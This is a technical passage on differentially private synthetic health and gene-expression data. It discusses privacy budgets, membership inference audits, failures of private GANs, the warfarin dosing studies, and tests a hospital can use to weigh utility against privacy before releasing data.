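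Adding noise can also reduce the loss. With 4,000 records or fewer, MST reproduced the correlations better at ε of 10 or more than it did without noise. A model that fits a small dataset too closely also copies its accidental patterns, and a little noise can blur these more than the real ones. A run without noise is therefore not always the best the generator can do. If a hospital's generator does better with noise than without it, the generator may be overfitting.

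### PATE-GAN has no simple non-private twin

For DP-SGD, an analyst can get a non-private version by turning off the clipping and the noise. Separating the privacy loss from the synthesis loss is harder for PATE-GAN, because its privacy also depends on dividing the patients among teachers. If the analyst removes the noise from the votes but keeps ten teachers, each one still learns from only a tenth of the patients. The loss from this division is due to the privacy method, but it would be counted as synthesis loss if the analyst removed only the noise. To estimate the whole loss from privacy, the analyst also needs a run with a single discriminator that learns from all the patients.

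In the *SynthCraft* test, PATE-GAN was the only one of four generators whose data predicted tumour purity worse than real data did. The other three had no comparable privacy protection. The published comparison does not include PATE-GAN without its privacy protection, so the noise, too few patients per teacher or unsuitable settings could explain the poor result.

Errors in the code are another source of doubt. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro could not reproduce PATE-GAN's original scores with six public implementations. They also found that all six leaked more private information than their stated guarantees allowed, and they identified 17 privacy violations in the code. An implementation that leaks too much is usually adding too little noise or letting some real data through without any. Its output may therefore look better than a correct version's at the same ε, which would lead a study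 that relied on it to underestimate the loss from noise.

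## What a privacy budget buys and how utility responds to it

A hospital that gives up utility to protect its patients needs to know how much protection it gets in return. The privacy budget sets a proven limit on what any attacker could learn. Researchers can also attack a generator themselves and measure how often they succeed. These two measures of protection can differ widely, and most of the debate over weak budgets is about which one to trust.

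### What the proof rules out

A membership inference attack gives each person a score and flags everyone above some threshold as a member of the training data. If the threshold wrongly flags only 1% of non-members, differential privacy limits the share of members the attack can flag to e^ε times 1%, plus δ. When ε is large, the same inequality with members and non-members swapped gives a tighter limit.

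That limit holds for every private procedure. If the hospital makes a single release with Gaussian noise, as Private-PGM does with its tables, the exact limit is much lower. With δ = 1/100,000, the two limits are roughly as follows:

| ε | Members found, any private procedure | Members found, one Gaussian release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

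Analysts have to calculate DP-SGD's own curve numerically. At ε = 100, the proof rules out nothing of practical interest in either column.

### What attacks have achieved

Chen and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on the VAE from their leukaemia study, the best overall of their five generators. They used AUC to measure how well the attack ranked training-set members above non-members, where guessing scores 0.5. Without privacy noise, the attack scored 0.949 when the attacker had the model itself and 0.614 when the attacker had only its output. At ε = 100, both scores fell to about 0.52.

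Loose privacy budgets may be enough in practice. The proof has to cover an attacker who knows every other patient's record and sees every step of training, while a real attacker would usually have only the synthetic data. Noise far too small to stop the attacker in the proof might still stop a real one. If so, a hospital could choose a loose budget and preserve more of the biological signal in the synthetic data.

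Alternatively, the attacks may have been too weak, or the AUC may not reflect their successes because it averages over all patients. An attack that identified 4% of the members with certainty and guessed about everyone else would also score 0.52. The three rare leukaemias make up 3.3% of the cohort, so an attacker could have recognised every one of those patients and still scored 0.52, although nothing suggests that this happened.

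Stronger attacks have since appeared. In *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a type of VAE from a public challenge. They tried to identify which patients in a cohort of 4,323, covering ten types of cancer, were in the VAE's training data. They had only the synthetic records and a reference cohort of 824 other patients. For each candidate, they compared the distance to the nearest synthetic patient with the distance to the nearest reference patient. A candidate unusually close to a synthetic patient was probably in the training data.

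This attack reached an AUC of 0.825 and identified 38% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The team then removed the 100 strongest patterns of variation from every record. Those patterns mostly reflect the type of cancer, which any good generator reproduces, and what remains is more specific to each patient. This raised the AUC to 0.895 and the share of members identified to 59.7%. The second result comes from a single random split of the data, so it is less certain than the first.

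The generator was not differentially private, so the audit did not break a privacy guarantee. Tucker and colleagues left the challenge's private generators to future work. But the audit does show that a failed attack proves little. Another established attack on the same VAE and the same patients scored 0.48, no better than guessing, and an auditor who had tried only that attack would have declared the data safe.

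An attack's success also depends on what other data the attacker has. In a test on 1,089 breast cancer patients with no separate reference cohort, the basic attack found 20% of members, and removing the strongest patterns did not help. Attacks on a dataset that a hospital has already released may therefore improve as public collections of expression data grow.

An attack can also succeed mainly because of how the data were prepared, not because of the generator. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested a widely used attack on two marginal-based methods, PrivBayes and MST. They trained each method hundreds of times on wine data, with and without one extreme sample. When the software read each column's minimum and maximum directly from the data, the attack was almost always right, even though the generators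 ran at ε = 1. When the team supplied the range or estimated it privately, the attack did little better than guessing in nearly every case, even with ε = 100 for both the preparation and the generator. The attack also failed at every budget against a record that lay within the range of the others.

The attack was therefore mostly detecting the leaked range. Its failure against a generator without that leak is weak evidence of what the generator itself reveals.

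Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 privacy experts to rate recommendations over three rounds. The panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to 0, and that differentially private synthetic data need the same attack tests as any other synthetic data. It also recommended running those tests on all records, not just a preselected group of vulnerable ones. Testing all records gives a fair picture of the risk to a typical patient, but the average can hide the risk to a few unusual patients, whom differential privacy is also meant to protect.

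On this evidence, a loose budget weakens known attacks, often by a lot. But a hospital that publishes at ε = 100 is relying on the results of the attacks it has tried, not on the formal privacy guarantee.

### How utility responds to a looser budget

Loosening the budget reduces the noise, so one would expect utility to rise steadily towards its level without privacy. Liu, Wang and Cheng (2022), in *On the Utility Recovery Incapability of Neural Net-based Differential Private Tabular Training*, tested this with 40 budgets between ε = 0.1 and ε = 4. They compared a CTGAN trained with DP-SGD, a CTGAN that uses PATE's noisy votes, and PrivBayes. They scored the synthetic data by training classifiers on it and testing them on real records.

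| Generator | Banknotes (1,372 records) | Iris flowers (150) | Advertising (400) | Titanic passengers (1,309) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN with DP-SGD | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| CTGAN with PATE | Rises above ε ≈ 3 | Rises above ε ≈ 1.5 | Flat | Flat |
| PrivBayes | Steady rise | Steady rise | Steady rise | Steady rise |

On the banknote data, where the task is to spot forgeries, all six classifiers trained on the DP-SGD version's data were right about 50% of the time at every budget. Classifiers trained on the PATE version's data did just as poorly until ε reached about 3, then improved quickly. Such a threshold is plausible for a method based on votes, because the labels stay nearly random until the noise falls below the teachers' majority.

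Liu and colleagues conclude that loosening privacy does not always restore utility. Their tables are tiny, though, and they did not run the GANs without noise, so the experiment cannot show whether the GANs would have worked even without it. The comparison also favours PrivBayes, because they ran it with DataSynthesizer, which Ganev and colleagues list among the software that reads column ranges directly from the data.

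*Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models* tested a much wider range of budgets, from ε = 0.01 to 10,000, and also found that PrivBayes improved steadily as the budget loosened. The GANs were less predictable, and for every model a looser budget sometimes made the data worse. One example is the private GAN that collapsed in the digit experiments of Bie and colleagues, where stopping early would have improved both privacy and data quality.

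### Reading a flat curve

A curve can be flat because utility is already near its ceiling. Diagnosis from the leukaemia data was like this because the task was so easy. A flat curve at the bottom has several possible causes:

- **The generator.** CTGAN's classification score on gene expression was very low even without noise, so no budget could have rescued it.
- **Clipping.** The clipping length usually stays the same when the budget changes, so the bias from clipping remains however small the noise becomes. This may be why Rahimian's hidden Markov model did no better at ε = 100 than at ε = 10.
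- **Optimisation.** The private GAN of Bie and colleagues improved greatly at the same ε when the discriminator took more steps. A plot of the first version against ε would have blamed privacy for a training fault.
- **Unused budget.** Many programs fix the noise multiplier and train for a set number of passes, or until the budget runs out. With σ = 1, batches of 64 and 20 passes, a cohort of 1,181 patients would finish at ε of about 7, by the rough scaling used earlier. Every larger budget would produce the same training run.

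A curve measured with the same settings at every budget will also understate how much utility can recover. With less noise, a GAN can use different batch sizes, clipping norms and numbers of steps, so settings chosen for ε = 1 may work poorly at ε = 50.

The leukaemia VAE's gene recovery dropped sharply between no privacy and ε = 100, then declined only slowly as ε decreased further. Relaxing ε within any range that offers real protection therefore recovered little of the loss.

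### A private GAN that worked

In the best-known success, *Privacy-Preserving Generative Deep Neural Networks Support Clinical Data Sharing* (2019), Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues used data from SPRINT, a clinical trial that compared intensive treatment of high blood pressure (a systolic target below 120) with standard treatment (below 140). They trained the GAN on 6,000 of the 6,502 participants who had attended the first 12 visits and kept the other 502 for testing. The data for each participant were systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and number of medications at each visit, or 36 values in all.

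The team trained the discriminator with DP-SGD at ε = 3.5. They also picked ten saved versions of the generator based on their performance on the real data, and sampled from all ten. Each choice added 0.05 to ε, for a total of ε = 4 with δ = 1/100,000.

Three doctors who treat high blood pressure each rated 100 participants, half of them synthetic, for realism on a ten-point scale. The synthetic participants averaged 5.18 and the real ones 5.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.333). The doctors also guessed each participant's treatment, and were right for 82.7% of the synthetic participants and 76.7% of the real ones. That gap could also be due to chance, or the generator may have exaggerated the difference between treatments.

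The ratings are limited evidence because the doctors scored real participants only about 5 out of 10. They could not confidently recognise real records, so their ratings will not reveal subtle faults in synthetic data.

The statistical comparisons are more informative. The team calculated the correlation between every pair of the 36 values in the real data and in the synthetic data, then measured how well the two sets agreed. Agreement was 0.965 without noise and 0.919 with it, where 1 would be perfect. In both the real and the private data, a medication was added about 15% of the time when a participant's blood pressure was above target. However, blood pressure varied more widely in the private data than in the real data.

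The team trained four types of classifier on the private synthetic data to predict a participant's treatment, and reports that they were accurate on the 502 real participants. The team compared the weights of three of these types with those of the same types trained on real data. Both versions relied on much the same values, unlike the private and real-data classifiers for breast cancer. In a second test, on intensive-care records with 45 values per patient, classifiers trained on private synthetic data predicted heart failure about as well as those trained on real data.

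This success does not carry over to genomics, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues state that they do not intend the method for high-dimensional genetic data. SPRINT had 167 participants per value, compared with 1.2 patients per gene in the reduced leukaemia data. The 36 values are three measurements repeated over time, so they probably vary in far fewer than 36 independent ways. The treatment also affects blood pressure at nearly every visit, so a classifier can combine many noisy signals. A drug response that depends on ten genes out of 20,000 would not provide that redundancy.

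The protection was also modest. The paper illustrates the guarantee with a man whose insurer puts his risk of a stroke at 0.09%, and calculates that joining a study at ε = 1 could raise that estimate to at most 0.18%. This calculation multiplies the risk by 1 + ε, which is close to the correct factor, e^ε, only when ε is small. The limit is actually 0.24% at ε = 1, and 4.9% at the trial's own ε of 4. If a stroke costs $30,000, the part of his premium that covers strokes could rise from $27 to about $1,470 at ε = 4.

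### Spending that the reported ε leaves out

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues counted the privacy loss from choosing among saved generators. Many studies count only the loss from training, so the true ε is larger than reported, or there is no valid ε. The leukaemia study left out several steps, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and the privacy losses from those steps differ a great deal.

Class frequencies can be protected with little loss of accuracy when classes are large. At ε = 1, protecting them means adding noise of about five patients to the count for each disease. That hardly affects the count of 508 for AML but greatly affects the count of 12 for acute lymphocytic leukaemia.

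**Scaling constants** are the averages and standard deviations used to put all genes on the same scale. GAN software may also need each gene's range. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) found that estimating column ranges privately in ordinary tables reduced utility by 2.5% to 8% on average.

Bin means, the averages that turn Private-PGM's quartiles back into numbers, would use far more of the privacy budget. If every gene runs from 0 to 1 and the quartile boundaries come from public data, each patient adds one value to each gene's totals, so the sensitivity is √958, about 31. At ε = 1, the noise on each total is about 150. A quartile holds about 295 patients, so the noise on its average is about 0.5, half the gene's range. A hospital could not publish useful averages on a reasonable privacy budget, so it would do better to take them from a public dataset, though another laboratory's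 measurements may run higher or lower than its own.

**Hyperparameter search** means training the generator with many settings and keeping the best. Chen and colleagues tuned five settings of their VAE. Trying three values of each would take 243 training runs, and if each run had ε = 1, the simple composition theorem could guarantee only a total of ε = 243. If the hospital publishes only the best run, better theorems give a much smaller total, though still more than for a single run. Tuning on public data from similar patients uses none of the privacy budget.

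**Several records per person** also weaken the guarantee, because ε usually protects one record. Single-cell studies measure thousands of cells from each donor. If the hospital treats each cell as a separate record, hiding a donor with 1,000 cells can require 1,000 times as much noise as hiding one cell. Capping each donor's total contribution avoids the extra noise but reduces how much the model can learn from each cell. Chen and colleagues left single-cell data out of their study for this reason. They point out that relatives raise a similar problem, and nobody has settled whether a family should include only parents and siblings or more distant relatives too.

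### Counting every step in one guarantee

An analyst can include these steps in one total, but the usual methods waste budget. Choosing a quartile boundary, adding Gaussian noise to a table and running DP-SGD each have their own best accounting method. Analysts convert all three to a common measure before adding them, and each conversion overestimates the privacy loss, so the hospital adds more noise than it needs.

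*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by tracking the full distribution of privacy loss for each step, instead of one number, and combining the distributions directly. A hospital chooses the overall guarantee and the share of the budget for each stage, such as 10% for preparing the data and 90% for generating it. The MixCal algorithm then adjusts the noise in all the stages together until the exact total meets the target.

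Better accounting yields small gains at a fixed ε. On four standard tables, the error on marginals fell by about 3% when the data needed no preparation and by over 2% when the budget also covered preparation. In a pipeline that included DP-SGD, the noise multiplier at ε = 1 fell from 2.34 to 2.18. Better accounting makes the reported ε more accurate with little extra effort, but it will not make a generator that fails at ε = 10 usable.

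A larger gain comes from setting the noise by attack risk instead of ε. If a hospital wants no attack to find more than 8% of its patients at a 1% false alarm rate, it would need an ε of about 2.1 under the general e^ε limit. Under the exact curve for Gaussian noise, ε = 4 is enough, which takes a little over half as much noise. On a standard table of census records, this approach cut the error by 51% at the same level of risk.

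They also audited their generator, a version of the marginal method AIM, by training 10,000 models on a worst-case pair of datasets. In terms of the same test, the proof limited an attack to finding 3.6% of members with 1% false alarms, and the audit showed that an attack could find about 3.4%. An attacker can therefore nearly reach the proven limit on worst-case data, and the gap that Chen and colleagues saw at ε = 100 depended on their data and choice of attack.

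Private preparation is still difficult for gene expression data. When the team's budget also had to cover preparation, errors rose on mostly numerical tables. Gene expression data are entirely numerical, and the 10% set aside for preparation would have to cover at least 958 genes. MixCal also leaves the hospital to choose how to split the budget, and the hospital can find the best split only by spending budget or testing on similar public data.

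## When the cost of the noise is too large

The private GAN that Chin-Cheong and colleagues trained on hospital stays had a noise cost of 0.10 in AUC, which left a score of 0.661. That loss would be too large if a published risk formula already scored 0.70, but it might not matter if the records were only for teaching students to use a hospital database. A noise cost has no natural threshold, so the hospital has to compare the private data with something else. Five tests cover most of what can go wrong:

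1. Size: is the noise on each feature smaller than the effect researchers want to find?
2. Baseline: do the private data give better answers than public data and published summaries?
3. Alternative: would a private answer to the one question, at the same ε, be more accurate?
4. Guarantee: does the smallest ε that gives useful data still protect patients?
5. Harm: what happens to people if the answer is wrong?

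### Size

The simplest release is a noisy average for every gene, with each gene's values scaled from 0 to 1. Rearranging the earlier noise formula gives the number of patients needed to reduce the noise to 0.05 per gene. The table uses ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, and halving ε doubles every patient count.

| Genes released | Patients needed, one average per gene | Patients needed, difference between two equal groups |
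|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 870 |
| 958 | 3,000 | 8,500 |
| 20,000 | 13,700 | 38,800 |

The values in the last column are larger because each group has only half the patients, which doubles the noise on its averages, and because the difference combines the errors of two averages.

Noise of 0.05 is small next to a difference of 0.3 in one gene. It is a bigger problem in a search through 20,000 genes for differences of 0.1, because about 450 genes with no real difference would seem to differ by at least that much in a given direction. Chance produces fewer than one such gene only when the effect is at least about four times the noise.

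The test can be too strict because it evaluates genes one at a time, while a classifier can combine hundreds of noisy genes, as in the leukaemia experiment. The hospital may also be able to reduce the noise. If public data give each gene's usual level and patients typically vary around it by 0.2, the hospital can subtract that level and cap each patient's remaining profile at a fifth of the original maximum length. This reduces the noise to a fifth, so 20,000 genes require about 2,700 patients instead of 13,700, but it introduces some bias for unusual patients.

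The test can also be too lenient. A GAN has to learn far more than a list of averages, so training on a cohort that passes may still produce a useless GAN.

### Baseline

Private synthetic data are worth releasing only if they improve on what researchers already have. For a common cancer, researchers may already have thousands of public expression profiles. For genotypes, published variant frequencies are enough to answer some questions, and PROVGEN uses them to repair its noisy records. A doctor choosing a drug dose can use the standard dose, which requires no patient data.

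Comparing the synthetic data with the baseline requires real patients' records, so publishing the result uses a little of the privacy budget. Suppose the hospital trains one classifier on public data and another on the synthetic data, then counts how many more held-out patients the second diagnoses correctly. One patient can change that count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of about ten patients. That is one percentage point with 1,000 held-out patients but five points with 200, so a small hospital may be unable to tell whether its synthetic data beat the baseline.

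Public data may also come from a different population than the one of interest. *Warfarin*, an article on dosing a common blood thinner, notes that any dosing formula must account for ethnic differences, including the genetic variants relevant to each population. Formulas for African-American, Indian and Chinese patients exist, but nobody had tested them in clinical trials when the article appeared. A hospital whose patients differ from those in public collections could have good reason to release data even if they look worse than the baseline on patients from elsewhere. For a rare disease there may be no public data to compare with.

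### Alternative

Many researchers who ask for a dataset want to answer one question, and a hospital can often answer it directly with much less noise. Montoya Perez and colleagues compared the rank test on synthetic data with a private version that runs on the real data, using 65% of ε to estimate the size of the smaller group and the rest to add noise to the test statistic. When two simulated groups did not differ, the private version reported a difference about 5% of the time, as it should, for every cohort size from 50 to 20,000 and every ε from 0.01 to 10.

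In a cohort of 500 men, it also found a real difference in levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, between those with high-risk and those with low-risk prostate conditions. The private test usually detected this difference at ε of 1 or above, whereas synthetic data from Private-PGM showed it more often when ε was at least 5 than when it was lower.

The GAN in the same study was trained on only two columns of data from 20,000 simulated people, yet its data produced very many false differences, and more of them as ε rose. Montoya Perez and colleagues kept the noise multiplier at 1.07 and saved each generator as its privacy loss passed 1, 2 and so on up to 10, so a larger ε meant more training, not less noise per step. The extra training apparently made the accidental gaps between the groups worse.

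Geneticists have similar tools. *Realizing privacy preserving genome-wide association studies* (Simmons and Berger, 2016) presents a faster private method for finding the SNPs most strongly associated with a disease. It scores each SNP by roughly how many people's records would have to change before its result crossed the significance threshold. Changing one person's record changes the score by at most one, so the method needs little noise. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* describes earlier work by Uhlerop and colleagues on releasing variant frequencies and test results for the relevant SNPs.

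Synthetic data have an advantage when nobody knows the questions in advance. Each direct answer uses some of the privacy budget, and someone at the hospital has to run the service and stop it when the budget runs out. This advantage holds only if there are many questions. With Gaussian noise, answering 100 questions about single genes takes only a fourteenth of the noise needed to publish all 20,000 averages.

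### Guarantee

A hospital can make almost any dataset useful by raising ε until the noise disappears. Rajotte and colleagues call this privacy-washing when the data have essentially no protection but still benefit from differential privacy's reputation. A hospital can guard against this by finding the smallest ε at which the data are useful, then considering whether it would have accepted that value if someone had proposed it at the start. Montoya Perez and colleagues cite proposals that ε up to 1 gives strong protection and that values up to 10 can still be useful, depending on the task and the data.

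But ε can greatly overstate the risk from a particular attack. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) shows this with a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin. The dose depends partly on the gene VKORC1, for which each patient has one of three genotypes. The imagined attacker has the model, every other patient's record, and everything about the target except this genotype.

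An attacker who always guessed the most common genotype would be right 36.7% of the time. The paper uses Fano's inequality to calculate a limit on the attacker's success from how much the model reveals about the genotype. With enough noise to give an ε of about 2, the attacker could be right at most about 43% of the time, while the model's dose predictions got only moderately worse. If the three genotypes were equally common, the ε = 2 guarantee alone would allow a success rate of up to 79%.

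This is a good reason not to reject a release on ε alone. However, the limit covers one secret in a small regression model, and a GAN trained on thousands of genes can leak information in many more ways. While ε covers every attack, the hospital would have to repeat the calculation for each one it was worried about.

### Harm and the warfarin study

The most complete attempt to measure harm is *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which studies warfarin dosing. Warfarin prevents strokes by slowing blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Doctors usually start with a fixed dose and adjust it over several weeks using INR, a measure of clotting time. The genes VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, explain about 54% of the variation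 in dose.

The team used records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. They trained dosing models on 2,644 patients with two private methods. One was a linear regression with noise added to the formula that the regression minimises. The other added noise to a histogram of the patients, produced a synthetic dataset from it, and fitted an ordinary regression to that. Neither was a GAN, but the histogram method is a simple equivalent of what a hospital would do with one. They then simulated clinical trials:

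1. Draw one of 853 other patients and simulate that person's response to warfarin from their genes and characteristics.
2. For two days, give either the fixed dose of 10 mg, a dose based on the ordinary regression, or a dose based on a private model.
3. For the rest of the 90 days, adjust the dose from the patient's simulated INR, as a clinic would. The predicted dose continues to affect the adjustments until day 7.
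4. Convert the INR values into risks of stroke, bleeding and death, using rates from earlier studies.

| ε | Private regression, compared with the fixed dose | Private histogram, compared with the fixed dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | More strokes, bleeding and deaths | More strokes, bleeding and deaths |
| 5 | More strokes, bleeding and deaths | More strokes and deaths, no significant increase in bleeding |
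| 20 and 100 | Fewer strokes and deaths, no significant change in bleeding | Fewer strokes, less bleeding and fewer deaths |

At ε of 5 or less, the risk of a bad outcome with the private models was up to 1.26 times as high as with the fixed dose. The models failed the baseline test, and patients would have been safer if their doctors had ignored the data and prescribed the fixed dose.

Fredrikson and colleagues also tried to infer patients' VKORC1 genotypes from the models, given each patient's dose and other details. With private regression at ε = 1, the attack did only about five points better than guessing. By ε = 20, it worked nearly as well as on a model without noise. So there was no ε at which the models both hid genotypes and improved on the fixed dose. The team concluded that where privacy and utility fundamentally conflict, controlling access may be the best answer.

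A year later, some of the same researchers found that most of the loss came from their choice of method. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) used the same data but added noise to the weights after fitting the regression. With suitable limits on the weights, one patient in a cohort of n can shift them by only about 1/n, so the noise shrinks as the cohort grows, unlike the noise in the 2014 regression method. The new models were almost as accurate as the non-private one even at ε = 0.1, and their simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death were much lower than those of the older private regression. At ε = 0.2, the mean squared error in the predicted dose was 1.82 for one version, compared with 22.57 for the older method.

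The better models also made genotypes easier to infer. At ε = 0.2 the attack succeeded 45% of the time, up from 35%. Wu and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the differential privacy guarantee. A model that predicts doses well has to capture the link between VKORC1 and dose, and anyone who knows a patient's dose can use that link to infer the patient's genotype.

The 2014 figures support this. On the model without noise, the attack beat guessing by up to 22 percentage points, but it was only about three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Most of its advantage over guessing would therefore have held for people who had never taken part. Differential privacy does not prevent such inferences, so adding noise until they fail will usually destroy the medical finding too. A fair version of the harm test should count only the extra risk to participants.

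Noise could remove the modest benefit of gene-guided warfarin dosing. *Warfarin* reports that in GIFT, a randomised trial of 1,650 patients, 10.8% of those given gene-guided doses died or had major bleeding, an excessive INR or a clot in a vein, compared with 14.7% of those whose doses were based on clinical information. An earlier trial, EU-PACT, also found a benefit, but another, COAG, did not.

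Noise can change treatment much more for some patients than for others. In *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at ε = 8 to choose fluid and drug doses in intensive care. For patients with low or moderate severity, it chose much the same doses as a model trained without noise. For the most severely ill, it chose larger doses of the drugs that raise blood pressure than that model did, closer to what doctors gave. The study involved no GAN, but an average over all patients could hide such a change, so the hospital should run the harm test separately for each group.

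The simulated deaths also depend on doctors following a model nobody has checked on real patients. Researchers who use synthetic data to choose which gene to study next would run a laboratory experiment before treating anybody. A wrong choice would then waste money and time, so the hospital could reasonably accept more noise.

### A thousand patients and 20,000 genes

Suppose a hospital has 500 patients who responded to a drug and 500 who did not, and wants to release private synthetic data so that others can find the genes responsible. Ten genes differ between the groups by 0.3, and the hospital sets ε = 1.

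The cohort is far too small to pass the size test. Even releasing simple averages would add noise of about 1.9 to each difference, six times the effect. Centring on public data would reduce the noise to about 0.4, which is still larger than the effect.

For the baseline, public cohorts of patients on the same drug, if any exist, would almost certainly be more informative than the private data. If none exist, there is no alternative to the private data, but genes picked from them would be little better than ones picked at random.

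The alternative is to choose ten genes with the exponential mechanism, scoring each gene by its total in one group minus its total in the other. At a total ε of 1, this would find about four of the ten decisive genes on average. Picking the ten genes whose noisy averages differ most between the groups would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of the decisive genes.

The guarantee test leads to the same conclusion. Reducing the noise to a quarter of the effect would require an ε well above 25, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

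The release does tolerably well only on the test of harm, because a laboratory would check the genes before anyone used them. That does not justify releasing a list that is almost entirely wrong, so the hospital should publish the private gene selection instead. The release might be acceptable if its purpose were to tell cancer types apart, since Private-PGM kept 85% to 91% of the real-data score at ε = 4 in the CAMDA benchmark, although the privacy guarantee did not cover some of its preparation.

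### Several thousand patients and a few dozen measurements

Suppose a clinic has 5,000 patients with 30 values each, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and wants to help others predict who will return to hospital. At ε = 1, the noise on each average is about 0.005, so the cohort easily passes the size test.

Even so, a private GAN may not work. Achterberg, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-agnostic synthetic data generation improves utility while retaining privacy*, tested a private GAN on four public tables. The scores below are AUCs for a linear model trained on each kind of data and tested on real people's data. CTGAN had no privacy noise.

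| Prediction | People | Features | Real data | CTGAN | Private GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 48,842 | 11 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.533 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 23 | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.555 |
| Student graduation | 4,424 | 36 | 0.910 | 0.860 | 0.499 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 0.909 | 0.812 | 0.574 |

The student table has almost the same shape as the SPRINT trial data, on which a private GAN did well at ε = 4. The private GAN here barely beat guessing even with 48,842 people and 11 features, where the noise on a simple average would be negligible. Its design or settings probably explain much of the failure, but the comparison doesn't include the same GAN without noise, so nobody can say how much. So the clinic can't rely on its cohort's size and would need to check its own generator against the baseline.

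The private warfarin regression of Wu and colleagues, trained on about 3,000 patients with 14 features, was nearly as accurate at ε = 0.1 as the non-private version. If readmission is the only question, the clinic should publish a private model like that one instead of a GAN. The model would have a stronger privacy guarantee than any private GAN that has succeeded on data of this kind.

If researchers will ask many questions that the clinic can't foresee, synthetic data make more sense. The clinic should probably try a marginal-based method first, since those usually do better on ordinary tables. A private GAN would pass the guarantee test only if the clinic accepts an ε of about 4, because the good evidence for smaller budgets comes from simpler methods. The harm would be low if others use the data to develop a model and then test it on real patients, but high if they use the model on patients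 without testing it first.

### Remedies and their prices

The easiest remedy is to release fewer genes, chosen without looking at the private data. With 50 genes from published studies, the noise on each difference in the 1,000-patient cohort falls from 1.9 to about 0.1, a third of the effect. The cohort then nearly passes the size test, but researchers can use the release only to check genes that someone already suspected, not to discover new ones.

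Achterberg and colleagues' generator applies a similar idea to a single prediction task. A neural network first learns which information in the records helps predict the target, and the generator reproduces only that information. On the student table, a linear model trained on the synthetic data scored 0.919, as well as one trained on real data. However, the method has no differential privacy guarantee, and a private version would also need noise in the first network.

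Pretraining on public data helps because the network no longer has to learn everything from the private records. Tramèr and Boneh (2021) found, in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, that simple linear models with hand-designed image features beat private neural networks trained from scratch at moderate privacy budgets. The networks needed either many more private images or features learned from similar public ones to do better. A hospital could likewise train a GAN on public tumour samples and use its own patients' data only for fine-tuning. The GAN could then reproduce a diagnosis that the noise would otherwise have hidden. But the public data must resemble the hospital's, which is least likely for rare diseases. When they do, the public data alone are also a stronger baseline for the GAN to beat.

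Pooling cohorts reduces the noise, since the noise on an average is inversely proportional to the number of patients. Fourteen hospitals with 1,000 patients each could together publish averages for 20,000 genes with noise of 0.05 at ε = 1. Two hospitals, with 2,000 patients between them, would be enough for the gene selection to find nearly all ten decisive genes.

The hospitals must add the noise once, to the combined total, because the noise on the pooled averages would be almost four times as large if each hospital added its own first. Filienko and colleagues add it once without any hospital revealing its records. Each hospital splits every number into three random shares and gives each of three servers two of them. For example, it could split 7 into 5, 12 and 6, which add up to 23, and 23 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 16. A server can learn nothing about the number from its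 two shares, but the servers can work together to add and multiply the hidden numbers and reveal only the noisy result.

The synthetic data were about as good as those produced when one organisation held all the records. With around 1,000 genes, the calculation took two to seven minutes if the servers followed the protocol, and between 80 minutes and six hours with protection against a server that did not. Filienko and colleagues estimate about six days for 20,000 genes and 4,323 patients. These times leave out network delays, because all three servers ran on one machine. The hospitals would also have to trust that no two servers collude, and to agree on how to process their measurements, a step the method does not yet do privately.

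Controlled access avoids adding noise. Researchers apply for the real data, sign agreements, take training and often work inside a secure computer system. This suits the 20,000-gene cohort, where the effect is too small to detect once any meaningful noise is added. However, access takes longer, fewer researchers get it, and patients have to rely on rules and supervision instead of a mathematical guarantee.

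Another option is to release the synthetic data only for software testing or exploration. A programmer needs records with the right columns and plausible values, so poor correlations do little harm. But random values in publicly known ranges might work just as well with no privacy loss, in which case the synthetic data fail the baseline test. Somebody might also ignore the restriction and publish a finding from the data.

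### The case for releasing imperfect data

Refusing to share data also does harm. Rajotte and colleagues describe a "privacy chill", in which caution slows or stops the sharing of health data, and cite a Canadian finding that it damaged the country's response to COVID-19. They see uses for synthetic data in teaching, in developing software that supports doctors' decisions and in studies that generate hypotheses. Data that is wrong in many details can still save researchers months in this work. For example, they could write and debug an analysis on synthetic patients while waiting for access to the real data.

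Even a poor gene list can help if checking a gene is cheap. In the earlier estimate for the leukaemia data, about 39% of the genes on Private-PGM's list really differed between diseases, compared with 31% of genes picked at random. A laboratory that tested 100 genes from the list would find about eight more real differences than one that tested the same number picked at random. That gain may be worthwhile for a disease with no public data.

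The argument is weaker when users cannot tell real differences from those the noise created. The hospital should publish the expected error rates with the data, and estimate them on simulated or public cohorts so that the estimates use no more of the privacy budget.

Releasing synthetic data also uses up privacy budget that the hospital might later want for a private test. The hospital would do better to plan both from the start, for example by using part of the budget for exploratory synthetic data and keeping the rest for private tests on the real records. But with a total ε of 1 and a cohort of 500, like the prostate patients, the remaining budget might be too small for the private test to detect a real difference reliably.
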